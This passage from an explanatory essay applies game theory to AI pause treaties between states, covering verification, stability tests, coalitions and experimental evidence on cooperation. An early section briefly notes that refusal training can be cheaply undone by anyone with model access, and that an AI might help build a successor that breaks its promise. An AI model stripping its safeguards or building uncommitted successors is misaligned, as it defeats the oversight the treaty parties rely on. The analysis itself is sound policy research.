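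**Hidden copies.** A state could show its rival a cooperative program and secretly run a different one. If the chance of this is h, a rival that pauses expects a payoff of 3 − 2h, and one that races gets 2, so it should pause only if h is below 50 per cent. But a state that could deceive its rival without being caught would earn 4 instead of 3, so without good inspections the rival should expect deception. Patell and Guest note that it is hard to verify even the AI systems a rival knows about. Ruling out unknown ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

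Even an honest state might struggle to prove what its AI would do. Tennenholtz's programs are a few lines of readable code, but today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Saklakov adds that working out whether an AI would gain from a conflict can be computationally intractable, even for someone who knows its goals exactly.

**Later modification.** The declining state needs the promise to hold indefinitely. As Patell and Guest point out, anyone with access to a model's inner workings can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. An AI that kept its promise might also help build a successor that didn't. A developer could try to make the rules permanent for the AI and all its successors, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them, and the same method could lock in a dictator's rules.

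Two rival states could try to avoid these problems by building one AI together and giving it the power to enforce their agreement. Each could inspect it from the start, and neither could change it alone. However, the AI would need enough force to stop either state from seizing it, and both states would have to trust it with that force.

A player that can bind itself can also extort the other. A could use a program to demand the lopsided deal from the repeated pause game, in which A races one time in three and B always pauses. If B submits anything else, A's program always races, so B gives in. B could have made the same demand if it had committed first. Because committing first is an advantage, governments might rush to hand over decisions to systems they don't yet understand.

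Patell and Guest also raise the possibility that adversaries would pressure the United States into unreasonable commitments once it could make binding ones. A president today can answer many demands by truthfully saying that no promise could bind her successors. She would lose that excuse if an AI could bind them.

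## Stability tests that use rankings, foresight and coalitions

The verdict on the treaty story depended on whether a strike was worth 1 or 3 to Rival, and stories rarely give enough information to justify such numbers. Judging which of two outcomes a government would prefer is usually easier. The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution, which Marc Kilgour, Keith Hipel and Liping Fang published in 1987, requires only a ranking of outcomes. They designed it with disputes over water and pollution in mind.

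*The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kilgour and Hipel, 2005) gives several reasons for not using an ordinary game. A game tree fixes the order of moves, but in a negotiation the players also have to decide when to act. Payoffs whose sizes matter are hard to measure, and they allow strategies that involve chance, which few advisers would recommend to a president deciding whether to attack. The drawback of rankings is that they can't describe cases where chance is essential, such as the treaty with false alarms, whose only equilibrium had Leader breaking out about 18 per cent of the time.

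### Howard's metagames

The graph model grew out of *metagame analysis*, which Nigel Howard set out in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. Howard thought something was wrong with a theory that predicts only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, when both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Following a suggestion by von Neumann and Morgenstern, he studied *metagames*, the games that would exist if one player chose its strategy after the others, knowing their choices.

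In the pause version of the prisoner's dilemma, letting B react to A's move isn't enough to produce a joint pause, because B does better by racing once A has paused. Now suppose A also knows B's policy before it moves. A can plan to pause if B's policy is to copy A, and to race otherwise. If B copies A, both pause and get 3. A would get only 2 by racing against a copier, and B would get at most 2 from any other policy, because A would race. The joint pause is therefore a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Tennenholtz later used a similar idea with programs that read each other's code, but Howard's players only need to foresee each other's reactions.

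Analysts can keep building further metagames on this one without end. Howard's theorems let them skip those metagames and check the original game with two fairly simple tests, which later became part of the graph model.

### The four tests

A graph model lists the players, the situations the world could be in, the moves each player can make from one situation to another, and each player's ranking of the situations. (The literature calls the situations "states", which is confusing when the players are countries.) The pause story has four situations, from "both pause" to "both race". Some moves can't be reversed. A country can restart an idle datacentre and shut it down again, but it can't take back a model it has published.

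Analysts can often build a ranking from a short list of priorities. *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Hipel, Fang and Kilgour, 2019) does this for climate talks between the United States and China. In the pause story, suppose A's first priority is that B pauses and its second is to race itself. A then ranks racing alone first, followed by the joint pause, the joint race and pausing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If A's second priority is instead to do the same as B, its ranking matches the one in the assurance game. Evidence for a government's priorities is probably easier to find than evidence for a numerical payoff such as 1.6.

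A *unilateral improvement* is a move that a player can make alone, from the current situation to one it ranks higher. The four main tests differ in how they treat such moves. A situation is stable for player A under

- *Nash stability* if A has no unilateral improvement;
- *general metarationality* if, after each of A's improvements, the others could respond in a way that leaves A no better off than where it started;
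- *symmetric metarationality* if the others could do this and A could not then escape, with one more move, to something better than where it started;
- *sequential stability* if the others could do this using only moves that are improvements for themselves.

A situation is an equilibrium under a given test if it is stable for every player. Howard devised the two metarationality tests. Niall Fraser and Hipel added sequential stability in 1979, because a player may not want to harm itself to punish someone else.

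| Test | Moves A looks ahead | How A expects the others to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | 1 | A doesn't consider responses |
| General metarationality | 2 | They punish A if they can, whatever it costs them |
| Symmetric metarationality | 3 | As above, but A also looks for a way out |
| Sequential stability | 2 | They punish A only if each step benefits the player who takes it |

Only sequential stability requires A to know how the others rank the situations. General metarationality is the easiest test to pass, since any situation that passes one of the other three passes it too. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) confirmed these relationships with the proof checker Lean.

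### Testing a joint pause

In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint pause fails the Nash test because A can improve its position by racing. But B can then race too, leaving A in a joint race, which A ranks below the joint pause. The joint pause therefore passes general metarationality. It also passes symmetric metarationality, because A can only leave the joint race by pausing alone, which A ranks even lower. It passes sequential stability because B prefers a joint race to being left behind, so B gains by responding. The same reasoning applies if B moves first.

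Some pauses fail the tests. In the deadlock game from the opening section, both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause, so B's response doesn't punish A.

| Joint pause in | Nash | General metarationality | Symmetric metarationality | Sequential stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Assurance game | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Chicken | fails | passes | passes | fails |
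| Harmony | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Deadlock | fails | fails | fails | fails |

In Chicken, B could punish A by racing, but B would rather give way. So if A is tempted to race, a joint pause is sequentially stable for A only when A prefers the joint pause to a joint race and B would rather race than be left behind. An analyst needs evidence for these two comparisons.

The treaty story gives the same result as Chicken. The treaty passes general metarationality because Rival could strike after a breakout, and Leader ranks a strike below the pause. It also passes symmetric metarationality, but would fail if Leader had a second, hidden site where it could finish the project after a strike. With or without that site, the treaty fails sequential stability because Rival prefers acquiescing to striking. It would pass if Rival preferred to strike.

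### Could they, or would they?

The 1995 contest over the DVD format shows how much this difference can matter. Philips and Sony had one design for a high-density disc, while Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner backed another. In May, representatives of Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft publicly urged the two camps to agree on one format. Both camps thought they needed the computer companies' support.

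Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, tested whether each camp had reason to hold back from launching its own disc. Under general metarationality, both camps had reason to hold back all year, because the computer companies could always refuse support or endorse the other disc. Under sequential stability, the result changed during the year. By the summer, Toshiba's camp seemed to believe that the companies favoured its design, so it no longer had a credible punishment to fear. In September, IBM told both camps that it would endorse a compromise, and restraint became stable again. The camps reached a general agreement on 15 September.

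Kato reconstructed the rankings herself, and the surviving accounts of that summer's private messages conflict, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Her general result doesn't depend on those accounts. Evidence about what others can do can change the results of all three tests that consider responses, but evidence about what they want to do can change only the result of the sequential stability test. An analyst who relied on general metarationality would therefore have to ignore Rival's public warning in the treaty story unless it revealed a new weapon.

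She also shows that a third party with unclear loyalties can deter two rivals at once if each rival treats contradictory evidence about the third party as a credible threat. If each dismisses such evidence, the third party may deter neither.

### Why a pass doesn't prove that restraint will hold

A stability test is a model of how a player thinks. If A's leaders look only one move ahead, they will break a pause that passes sequential stability. Kilgour and Hipel suggest the Nash and metarationality tests for cautious players who may not know what others want, and sequential stability for players who are more confident that they know. They also describe tests for players who look further ahead and will accept a temporary loss to gain later.

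Once software made the calculations quick, analysts began to run all the tests and keep any situation that was stable for every player under some suitable test. That makes sense for finding possible settlements, but it gives a scenario several chances to pass, so an analyst checking one should choose a test for each actor beforehand. A pause that is stable only under general metarationality depends on the actors fearing punishments that nobody would want to carry out.

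Even a player who thinks in the right way may not be deterred, because the player has to expect the response and the response has to arrive in time. The standard graph model assumes that every player always knows the current situation, so it can't represent secret projects. If Rival preferred to strike, the treaty would pass the sequential stability test, but with the earlier payoffs Leader would still break out if inspectors caught fewer than one in three breakouts.

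The rankings also treat each situation as a final outcome, so they leave out whatever A gains before B responds. In the yearly pause game, a state that cares less than half as much about next year as about this year will break the pause, but the sequential test can't account for that impatience.

If A could build superintelligence before B reacted, the model would need a fifth situation, in which A has already won. A could move there directly from the joint pause, and B would have no move left that could hurt A. The pause would fail all four tests. The rankings of the original four situations would stay the same, so leaving out the fifth would give the opposite answer.

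*A New Time-Sensitive Graph Model for Conflict Resolution with Simultaneous Decision-Maker Moves* (2025) adds a duration to each move and a deadline to the dispute. A player can make a move only if there is enough time to finish it, and the others don't learn what the move is until it is complete. Suppose A needs six months to finish a secret project and B needs four months to restart its own. If the race ends when A finishes, B learns of A's project too late to respond.

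### When two players leave together

The four tests so far consider only one player leaving at a time. A joint race in the prisoner's dilemma passes all of them, so it looks very secure. Neither state wants to pause alone, but both would gain by pausing together. Kilgour and his colleagues call such a joint move from one equilibrium to a better one an *equilibrium jump*.

Robert Aumann introduced a stricter standard in 1959. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can make all its members better off by changing strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. If both players are racing, both would gain by pausing together, but once both have paused, either would gain by racing again on its own.

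A group's plan may also fail because its members would cheat each other. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston therefore proposed *coalition-proof equilibrium*. It rules out an outcome only if some group would gain from a plan to deviate that no smaller group within it would gain by breaking. Again, only breaks that would themselves last count. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the outcome in which both states race is coalition-proof, because each state would break an agreement to pause.

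A three-player story can pass every check on single players and still fail. Suppose states A, B and C have agreed to a pause. A has most of the world's advanced chips, B has the best algorithms, and neither can build superintelligence without the other. C has no programme of its own and nothing to gain by joining one. The numbers below show only the order of each state's preferences.

| What happens | A | B | C |
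|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep the pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A breaks out alone and fails | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B breaks out alone and fails | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B build superintelligence together | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Neither A nor B would break the pause alone, so the pause is a Nash equilibrium. But A and B would both gain from a joint project, so it isn't a strong equilibrium. It isn't coalition-proof either, because a partner that pulled out of the project would fall from 4 to 3.

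Now suppose A could copy B's algorithms during the project and finish without B. A would like this outcome best, and it would leave B as badly off as C. B should expect this and refuse to join, so B's distrust of A protects C. The pause is then coalition-proof, but it is still not strong, because A and B would gain if they could trust each other.

C may also be able to protect itself. The graph model has coalition versions of all four tests, and three of them consider responses by players outside the group. If C makes machines that both chip industries need, it could stop the project by cutting off the supply. The pause would pass the coalition version of sequential stability if C preferred cutting off the supply to being dominated, and if neither A nor B ended up better off than under the pause. As before, C would have to find out about the project in time.

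The work of checking groups grows quickly with the number of actors. A treaty with ten signatories has ten possible lone defectors and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. A scenario's author can ignore most of these groups but should at least consider the pairs whose strengths complement each other.

### Polluted water in Elmira

In 1991 the town of Elmira, Ontario, had a carcinogen in the groundwater that supplied all its taps. The provincial environment ministry ordered Uniroyal Chemical to clean it up. The ministry could soften its order, and the local governments could support the original one. Uniroyal could delay by appealing, accept the order, or abandon its Elmira plant.

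Kilgour and Hipel's model of the dispute has nine situations. Three are stable for everyone under all the tests:

- Uniroyal keeps delaying, and the local governments support the original order.
- The ministry softens the order and Uniroyal accepts it, despite the local governments' support for the original.
- Uniroyal abandons the plant.

The third is stable because nobody can move away from it. Tests for single players can't distinguish between the first two, but a coalition test can. To get from the stalemate to the compromise, the ministry has to soften the order and Uniroyal has to accept it, and neither would do its part alone. In the model's rankings, both prefer the compromise to the stalemate, while the local governments prefer the stalemate. The ministry and Uniroyal are therefore in the same position as A and B in the three-state story.

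Events went much as they did in the model. Uniroyal agreed to a clean-up in October 1991, and by early November the regional government wanted the deal halted. The researchers published the model after the deal, so it wasn't a prediction, and the rankings were their own judgments. But it does explain how a stalemate ended when no party would leave it on its own. Takehiro Inohara and Hipel later used the same dispute to demonstrate their own coalition tests, as Tokyo Tech News reported.

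Other researchers have applied the graph model to labour negotiations, peacekeeping and arms control, but there seems to be no published application to AI governance. One technique that Hipel and colleagues describe would suit AI governance well. A computer starts with a desirable situation, such as a climate agreement, and works out which rankings would make it stable, rather than starting with rankings and looking for stable situations. For an AI treaty, it would list the preferences each government must have for the treaty to hold, and people who know those governments could compare the list with the evidence.

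## Whether a profitable deviation makes a scenario implausible

With its original payoffs, the treaty story failed because Leader would do better by breaking out. It is tempting to conclude that a real treaty like this one would collapse. Written out in full, that argument runs:

1. The payoffs in the game are the ones the actors really have.
2. The profitable deviation is open to the actor, and the actor sees it.
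3. Actors do what pays them best.
4. So the events in the story would not happen.

Any of the three premises can be false even if the analyst has solved the game correctly.

### Are these the actors' own payoffs?

In the treaty story, Leader's payoffs were 10 for dominance, 6 for the pause and 0 for loss of control, which fit a fairly bold president. If she considers loss of control much worse, at −20, an unpunished breakout is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 instead of 8. That is less than the 6 she gets from the pause, so she complies even without a threat from Rival. An unpunished breakout is profitable only if she values loss of control above −10, the point at which the breakout and the pause are worth the same.

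Nothing in the story shows which side of −10 she is on. The accidents frightened her enough to sign, but she still asked about a secret project. An analyst can therefore report the range of payoffs for which the treaty holds instead of a single verdict. For Leader, acting without fear of a strike, the range depends on the risk of losing control:

| Risk of losing control | Leader complies unprompted if loss of control is worth less than |
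|---|---|
| 5% | −70 |
| 10% | −30 |
| 20% | −10 |
| 30% | −3.3 |
| 40% | 0 |

Whether the treaty holds also depends on Rival's payoffs. At a 20 per cent risk, if loss of control is worth less than −3 to Rival, Rival gets less from letting the project continue than the 1 it gets from striking. Its threat to strike is then credible, and Leader complies even if loss of control is worth 0 to Leader. So the treaty fails only if loss of control is worth more than −10 to Leader and more than −3 to Rival, each on its own scale.

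Someone who knows the two governments may not know what −10 means, but the same result can be restated as two questions. Would Leader's president give up the pause for an 80 per cent chance of dominance and a 20 per cent chance of losing control? And would Rival let such a project run rather than bomb it? The treaty fails only if both answers are yes. Roussel and colleagues similarly map when the states pause or race, with the capability gap on one axis and the harm from losing control on the other.

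A supporter of the story who infers from Leader's compliance that she values loss of control at less than −10 is reasoning in a circle. Critics can make the same mistake by assuming that governments always want dominance most and then concluding that no treaty can last. An analyst can test a payoff against the actor's other decisions. For example, a president who values loss of control at −20 should also turn down a legal project that carries a 20 per cent risk of it. If she approves such a project two chapters later, the payoff was wrong.

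The check can still be useful when the payoffs are uncertain. If the treaty fails at every defensible value, the exact value doesn't matter. Anyone who objects to the payoffs should be able to name one that would reverse the conclusion and give a reason to believe it.

### Does the actor see the deviation?

The president values a breakout at 8 and compliance at 6 because her advisers put the risk of losing control at one in five. If they had told her it was one in two, a breakout would have looked worth only 5, and she would have complied, even if the true risk was still one in five. Roussel and colleagues point out that decisions depend on the perceived cost of losing control, but their model treats that cost as an objective number that both states know, and they leave differing beliefs to later work. An analyst needs the government's own estimate of the risks to predict what it will do,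 and the actual risks to predict what happens afterwards.

Leader may also not know what Rival wants. Suppose Rival's government could be one of two kinds. One gets 3 from a strike and would carry out its threat, while the other gets 1 and would acquiesce. Breaking out is worth 5 to Leader against the first kind and 8 against the second, so Leader complies if it thinks the first kind is more than two-thirds likely. The treaty can then hold even if Rival is bluffing.

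Such a mistake can last, because Leader never breaks out and so never discovers the bluff. In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the economist David Levine describes the same kind of mistake in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A proposer who always offers half may never learn that she could have kept a little more.

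The best reply is to include the actors' beliefs in the game and run the check again. The story then has to explain where a false belief came from and why nobody corrected it. Leader has intelligence agencies that study Rival's intentions, and generals who would welcome evidence that the threat is empty. It is easy to believe that a bluff could survive a tense month, but a story in which it survives ten years of scrutiny needs more explanation.

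A deviation must be possible as well as visible. If Leader's engineers would refuse to work on a secret project, or would leak it within a week, the president doesn't have the option shown in the game tree.

### Do people take what pays?

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma played for money, defecting always earns a player more than cooperating. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured how often 1,993 people cooperated. In one experiment, students and online workers each played eight versions of the game, did not learn the other players' choices until the end, and were paid for one version picked at random. Depending on the version, 28 to 49 per cent of the students and 40 to 60 per cent of the online workers cooperated. In another experiment, 1,609 online workers played one version each, and 47 to 64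 per cent cooperated.

People cooperated more when mutual defection paid less. Two cooperators always earned 500 points each. About 59 per cent of the people who played once cooperated when two defectors earned 200 each, compared with about 52 per cent when two defectors earned 400. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, concluded from 96 earlier studies that the risk of cooperating alone best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data and found no clear effect of that risk in games where mutual cooperation produces the most money in total.

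The numbers in these experiments measure only money, so the results don't show that people ignore their own payoffs. Someone who would feel bad about exploiting a cooperator may like mutual cooperation best, which would make the game an assurance game for her. A scenario analyst who derives a government's preferences only from wealth and military power may make the same mistake as an economist who counts only the money.

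#### The centipede game

A different experiment tested whether people reason backwards from the end of a game. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger of two pots of money, which ended the game, or pass, which doubled both pots. The four-turn version had these payoffs:

| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
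|---|---|---|
| First player takes at turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At turn 4 of the centipede game, the second player does better by taking the money than by passing. The first player should expect this and take it at turn 3, and so on back to turn 1. Yet *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of 662 games ended at the first turn. The players were students who never met the same opponent twice. Of the 138 students, one took the money at every opportunity and nine always passed, according to an article in Caltech's magazine, *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering and Science, 1994).

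McKelvey and Palfrey first suggested that a few players were altruists, and that selfish players imitated them for a while to let the pots grow. With Mark Fey, they later tested a version in which the total stayed the same and was split evenly at the start, so an altruist had no reason to pass. More than half of those games still went past the first turn.

Passing early can make sense for a selfish player who doubts that the other will follow the theory. At turn 1, the first player can take 40 cents or pass and hope to take $1.60 at turn 3. Passing is better if she thinks the chance that the second player will also pass is above about 14 per cent. Iriberri and colleagues gave people 16 different centipede games and found that altruism explained very little. Most departures from equilibrium were consistent with players either making mistakes or assuming that others thought fewer steps ahead.

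Chess players are a useful comparison because they practise thinking ahead, but studies of them disagree sharply. In one by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, 69 per cent of centipede games between chess players ended at the first turn. In a similar experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments, reported in *Checkmate* by Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), the figure was 3.9 per cent. None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first took the money. The same players also played a counting game that one side can always win by reasoning backwards from 100. Of those who made no mistakes in that game, none stopped at the first turn of the centipede. Levitt and colleagues' result shows that people who can reason backwards may still choose not to act on that reasoning.

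This matters for the ten-year pause, which unravelled because both states knew when it would end. Suppose A thinks B may be cooperative, meaning that B pauses until it sees A race. If A races from the start, it gets 22 over the ten years if B is cooperative and 20 if B always races. If A pauses until B races, and otherwise races only in the tenth year, it gets 31 if B is cooperative and 19 if B always races. A should therefore start by pausing if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that B is cooperative. A failure that depends on ten steps of backward induction is much weaker evidence against a story than one that depends on a single choice, like Rival's choice after a detection.

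#### Cheap and costly mistakes

Since people make mistakes, the size of a profitable deviation matters too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better options more often but not always. In its usual form, a player with two options chooses the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(−λ × (payoff from first − payoff from second)))

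Here λ measures how precise the player is. At 0, the player picks either option with equal probability, and as λ grows, the player nearly always picks the better one. With λ at 1, a player picks an option that is better by 0.6 about 65 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. Mistakes that lose more payoff are therefore rarer. It is an equilibrium because the players also correctly expect how often the others will make each mistake.

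McKelvey and Palfrey extended the idea to game trees in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Applied to the treaty story with its original payoffs, it gives:

| λ | Rival strikes after a detection | Leader complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 41% |
| 1 | 35% | 28% |
| 2 | 23% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

Striking lowers Rival's payoff by only 0.6, so Rival might do it by mistake. Leader has to allow for that, which makes breaking out less attractive. When λ is 1, a breakout is worth about 6.9 to Leader instead of 8.

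Now suppose loss of control is worth −9 to Leader and everything else stays the same. The treaty still fails the ordinary check, because an unpunished breakout is worth 6.2 to Leader and the pause is worth 6. But with λ at 1, Leader complies about 63 per cent of the time. A story that fails the check this narrowly may still be more likely than not to happen.

Nobody knows the right λ for a government. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) warns that a value that fits one experiment may not fit another. There is also a risk of circularity. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that a modeller who can choose any pattern of errors can fit any behaviour in any payoff table. Goeree and colleagues reply that this can't happen under the usual assumption that errors for each option are independent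 and follow the same distribution.

Under that assumption, players can't choose the worse of two options more than half the time, so cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma must stay below 50 per cent. In Gächter and colleagues' single-game experiment, cooperation was above 50 per cent in six of the eight versions. Mistakes alone can't explain that, so many of those players probably cared about something besides their own money.

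#### From students to states

Governments have more at stake than students, and employ people to find their best options. Players do seem to take the money sooner when the stakes are higher. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, players took the money at the first turn in 7 per cent of ordinary four-turn games and 15 per cent of those with higher payoffs, according to the teaching site EconPort. Goeree and colleagues report that players stopped earlier when they could win thousands of dollars, but still usually not at the first turn.

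Practice also makes players more likely to take a profitable deviation. Later centipede games in a session tended to end sooner, and cooperation fell to 20 to 25 per cent in the second half of one prisoner's dilemma experiment where partners kept changing. Governments have fought over trade and borders many times, but none has been through a race to superintelligence, so a cabinet would be as new to it as a student in the first round is to the game, though the cabinet would have better advisers.

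States, like students, probably respond to what they expect from each other and are less likely to pass up a large gain than a small one. But a 40 per cent cooperation rate among students does not imply a 40 per cent chance that a state will keep a treaty. The states' payoffs are supposed to include everything they care about, so any generosity is already counted.

#### AI systems as players

In some scenarios, AI systems also make the choices, and researchers can test those systems directly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated in 69 to 71.5 per cent of prisoner's dilemma choices, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated in 1.5 to 6.3 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time on average in one-shot games. A model's developer explained more of the variation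 in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

Large language models make poor stand-ins for people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent. Each either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. Models may also respond less than people do to a change in incentives. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. The largest drop for any model was from 93 to 88 per cent.

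Language models share at least one human departure from equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each player has to be unpredictable, so in equilibrium a player's odds of choosing each option depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on their own. Levine describes an experiment in which raising one of a player's prizes from 80 to 320 should have left that player choosing each option half the time, but 96 per cent chose the option with the large prize. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found the same tendency in six models that reason before answering. Their measured response to their own prize was between 0.33 and 0.36, while the equilibrium response is zero.

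If an AI system makes a government's decisions in a scenario, it therefore matters which system it is. Tests on that system would be better evidence than equilibrium theory or the behaviour of students, although a model that cooperates in a short game for points might act differently when it controls a country's armed forces.

### Why passing is weak support

If Rival gets 3 from a strike, the treaty story passes the test and a breakout fails. Passing is informative in that case because the game rules out the main alternative. In the assurance game, a joint race and a joint pause both pass, so passing doesn't favor either prediction.

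In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Goeree and colleagues note that every possible offer is consistent with Nash equilibrium, because the second player could plan to refuse anything lower. Checking for profitable deviations therefore can't rule out a story in which the proposer gives away $9, or one in which she gives away $1. Long games between patient states have a similar problem, because the folk theorem shows that many outcomes can be equilibria.

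Allowing for small errors in the payoffs makes failures less decisive, but it lets more stories pass. Levine suggests judging a prediction by how much the players lose compared with their best option. In ultimatum experiments they lost an average of $0.99 per game out of $10, so the theory did better than the generous offers suggest. But with that much tolerance, a world where half the proposers offer $5 passes, and so does one where everyone offers 5 cents. In the treaty story, Leader gains 2 by breaking out. If each payoff could be wrong by 1, the pause and the breakout could both be worth 7, and the check could no longer show which one Leader prefers.

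Quantal response is one way to choose between equilibria. As λ grows from 0, play in nearly all games approaches a single equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium that Daskalakis and colleagues used for *Romeo and Juliet*. In a symmetric assurance game, this is the equilibrium where each side makes the choice that would be best if the other were equally likely to make either choice.

In the Rand model, with the earlier numbers, this method selects the joint race if the shared cost is below 3.2 and joint restraint if it is above. But two governments that have just spent a year negotiating a treaty don't start by expecting each other to choose at random. If the negotiations have made each 90 per cent confident that the other will show restraint, joint restraint can hold even at a shared cost of 2, which requires each to be 80 per cent confident. A story that includes the negotiations and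 shows why they convinced each side therefore gives a reason to expect restraint that the payoffs alone don't.

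## What a payoff matrix leaves out of a story

An analyst has to leave out nearly everything in a story to turn it into a payoff table, and some of the omissions change the result. For example, a year of negotiations may convince two governments that each will keep a treaty, but the table would not include the negotiations.

The stag hunt is a good example because we can compare the game with the passage it came from. Rousseau describes a hunting party that catches its deer only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. A textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole turns this into a game by filling in what it calls "a few details". Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, find that phrase misleading. The textbook does spell out the passage's implication that each hunter prefers half a stag to a hare. But it also ignores the hunters' reputations,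 assumes that they can't see each other, and cuts the party to two.

The number of hunters makes a large difference. In the two-hunter textbook version, half a stag is worth 2 and a hare is worth 1, so a hunter should stay if she is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will. If ten hunters all have to stay, each share is still worth 2, and the hunters decide independently, she has to be about 93 per cent confident in each of the other nine. A pause that needs ten countries can fail for the same reason, even if it looks secure when modelled as a two-player game.

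### Divided actors

In the treaty story, Leader is one player because its president makes the decision. In a variant, a private laboratory can start the secret project without asking her. The pause hurts the laboratory's business, so compliance is worth only 3 to it, but its other payoffs are the same as Leader's. Rival's strike is credible, and inspectors still detect half of all breakouts.

| | Comply | Break out |
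|---|---|---|
| Government | 6 | 5 |
| Laboratory | 3 | 5 |

The government would keep the treaty, but the laboratory would break it. Inspectors would have to catch more than 83 per cent of breakouts to deter the laboratory, compared with 33 per cent for the government.

The obvious fix is to make the laboratory a player and give the government some power over it. A fine or prison sentence would have to lower the laboratory's payoff by more than 4 each time inspectors caught it. Its payoff would then be below −2, so its directors would have to fear punishment more than loss of control, which is worth 0 to them. It may be easier to pay the laboratory for the work it gives up, so that compliance is worth more than 5.

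Rival can now also tell the president about the project instead of bombing it. She would rather return to the pause than suffer a strike, so she shuts the project down. But if returning to the pause is the worst that can happen to her, a laboratory that tries to break out is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 to her, more than the 6 she gets when it complies. This gives her a reason not to look too closely at what the laboratory is doing, and gives Rival a reason to doubt that the laboratory acted alone.

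Roussel and colleagues list these "nested games" inside a country among the things their model omits. Their example is American presidential elections, which can make short-term decisions matter more to the ruling party than the country's long-term interest. In the yearly pause game, a president in her final year who cares only about her time in office would count the immediate gain from racing and ignore the later losses.

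Splitting a player into several is worthwhile only where the parts would choose differently, because each new player needs its own payoffs and evidence to support them.

### Moves that nobody listed

A game lists every move in advance, but people in a crisis often find new ones. Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the 1960s, said that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them.

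In a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom similarly objected that people who use the classic models treat the players as unable to change their situation. Investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose, but people who share a resource such as a fishery can talk to each other. Whether they can change the rules is a factual question, and the answer varies by case. Two governments with a hotline and diplomats can also talk, so they are more like the fishers than the prisoners.

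The treaty story failed with its original payoffs because Rival would get 1.6 from acquiescing and only 1 from striking. But one of Rival's engineers might find a way to cut the power to Leader's datacentres for months without hurting anyone. If doing so is worth 4 to Rival and leaves Leader with 3, Rival will do it. Breaking out is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 to Leader, so Leader complies and the story passes.

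This option can save the treaty only if Leader knows about it beforehand. If the engineer thinks of it only after the inspectors have found the project, it may still stop the project, but Leader will already have broken out, expecting to get 8.

An analyst can't list unknown moves but can work out what such a move would have to achieve. Here, the treaty would hold if Leader expected any response that Rival prefers to acquiescing and that leaves Leader with a payoff below 4. Experts in sabotage, sanctions or diplomacy can then say whether any real option meets those conditions. Exercises also help because players will try moves that the designer never considered.

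The economist Ariel Rubinstein gives a comic version of this problem in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026). He starts from a Chekhov story in which an employer pretends to cheat his timid governess, Yulia, to see whether she will protest. In Rubinstein's version, the employer has 17 excuses for taking a ruble from her wages of 40. She can accept each deduction or quit, which would cost her the equivalent of 8.5 rubles and him 100. Working backwards, he reasons that she would accept the last eight deductions, because together they cost less than quitting. With nine excuses left, she would quit if he took another ruble, so he would stop there. He therefore expects to take exactly eight rubles.

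Yulia refuses the first deduction and stands up, revealing a packed suitcase. The employer's game left out the possibility that she had prepared to leave before the game started. His prediction that she would give in also had little room for error, since by his own figures quitting was only half a ruble worse for her. If she already had another job waiting, she was right to go.

### Preferences that change

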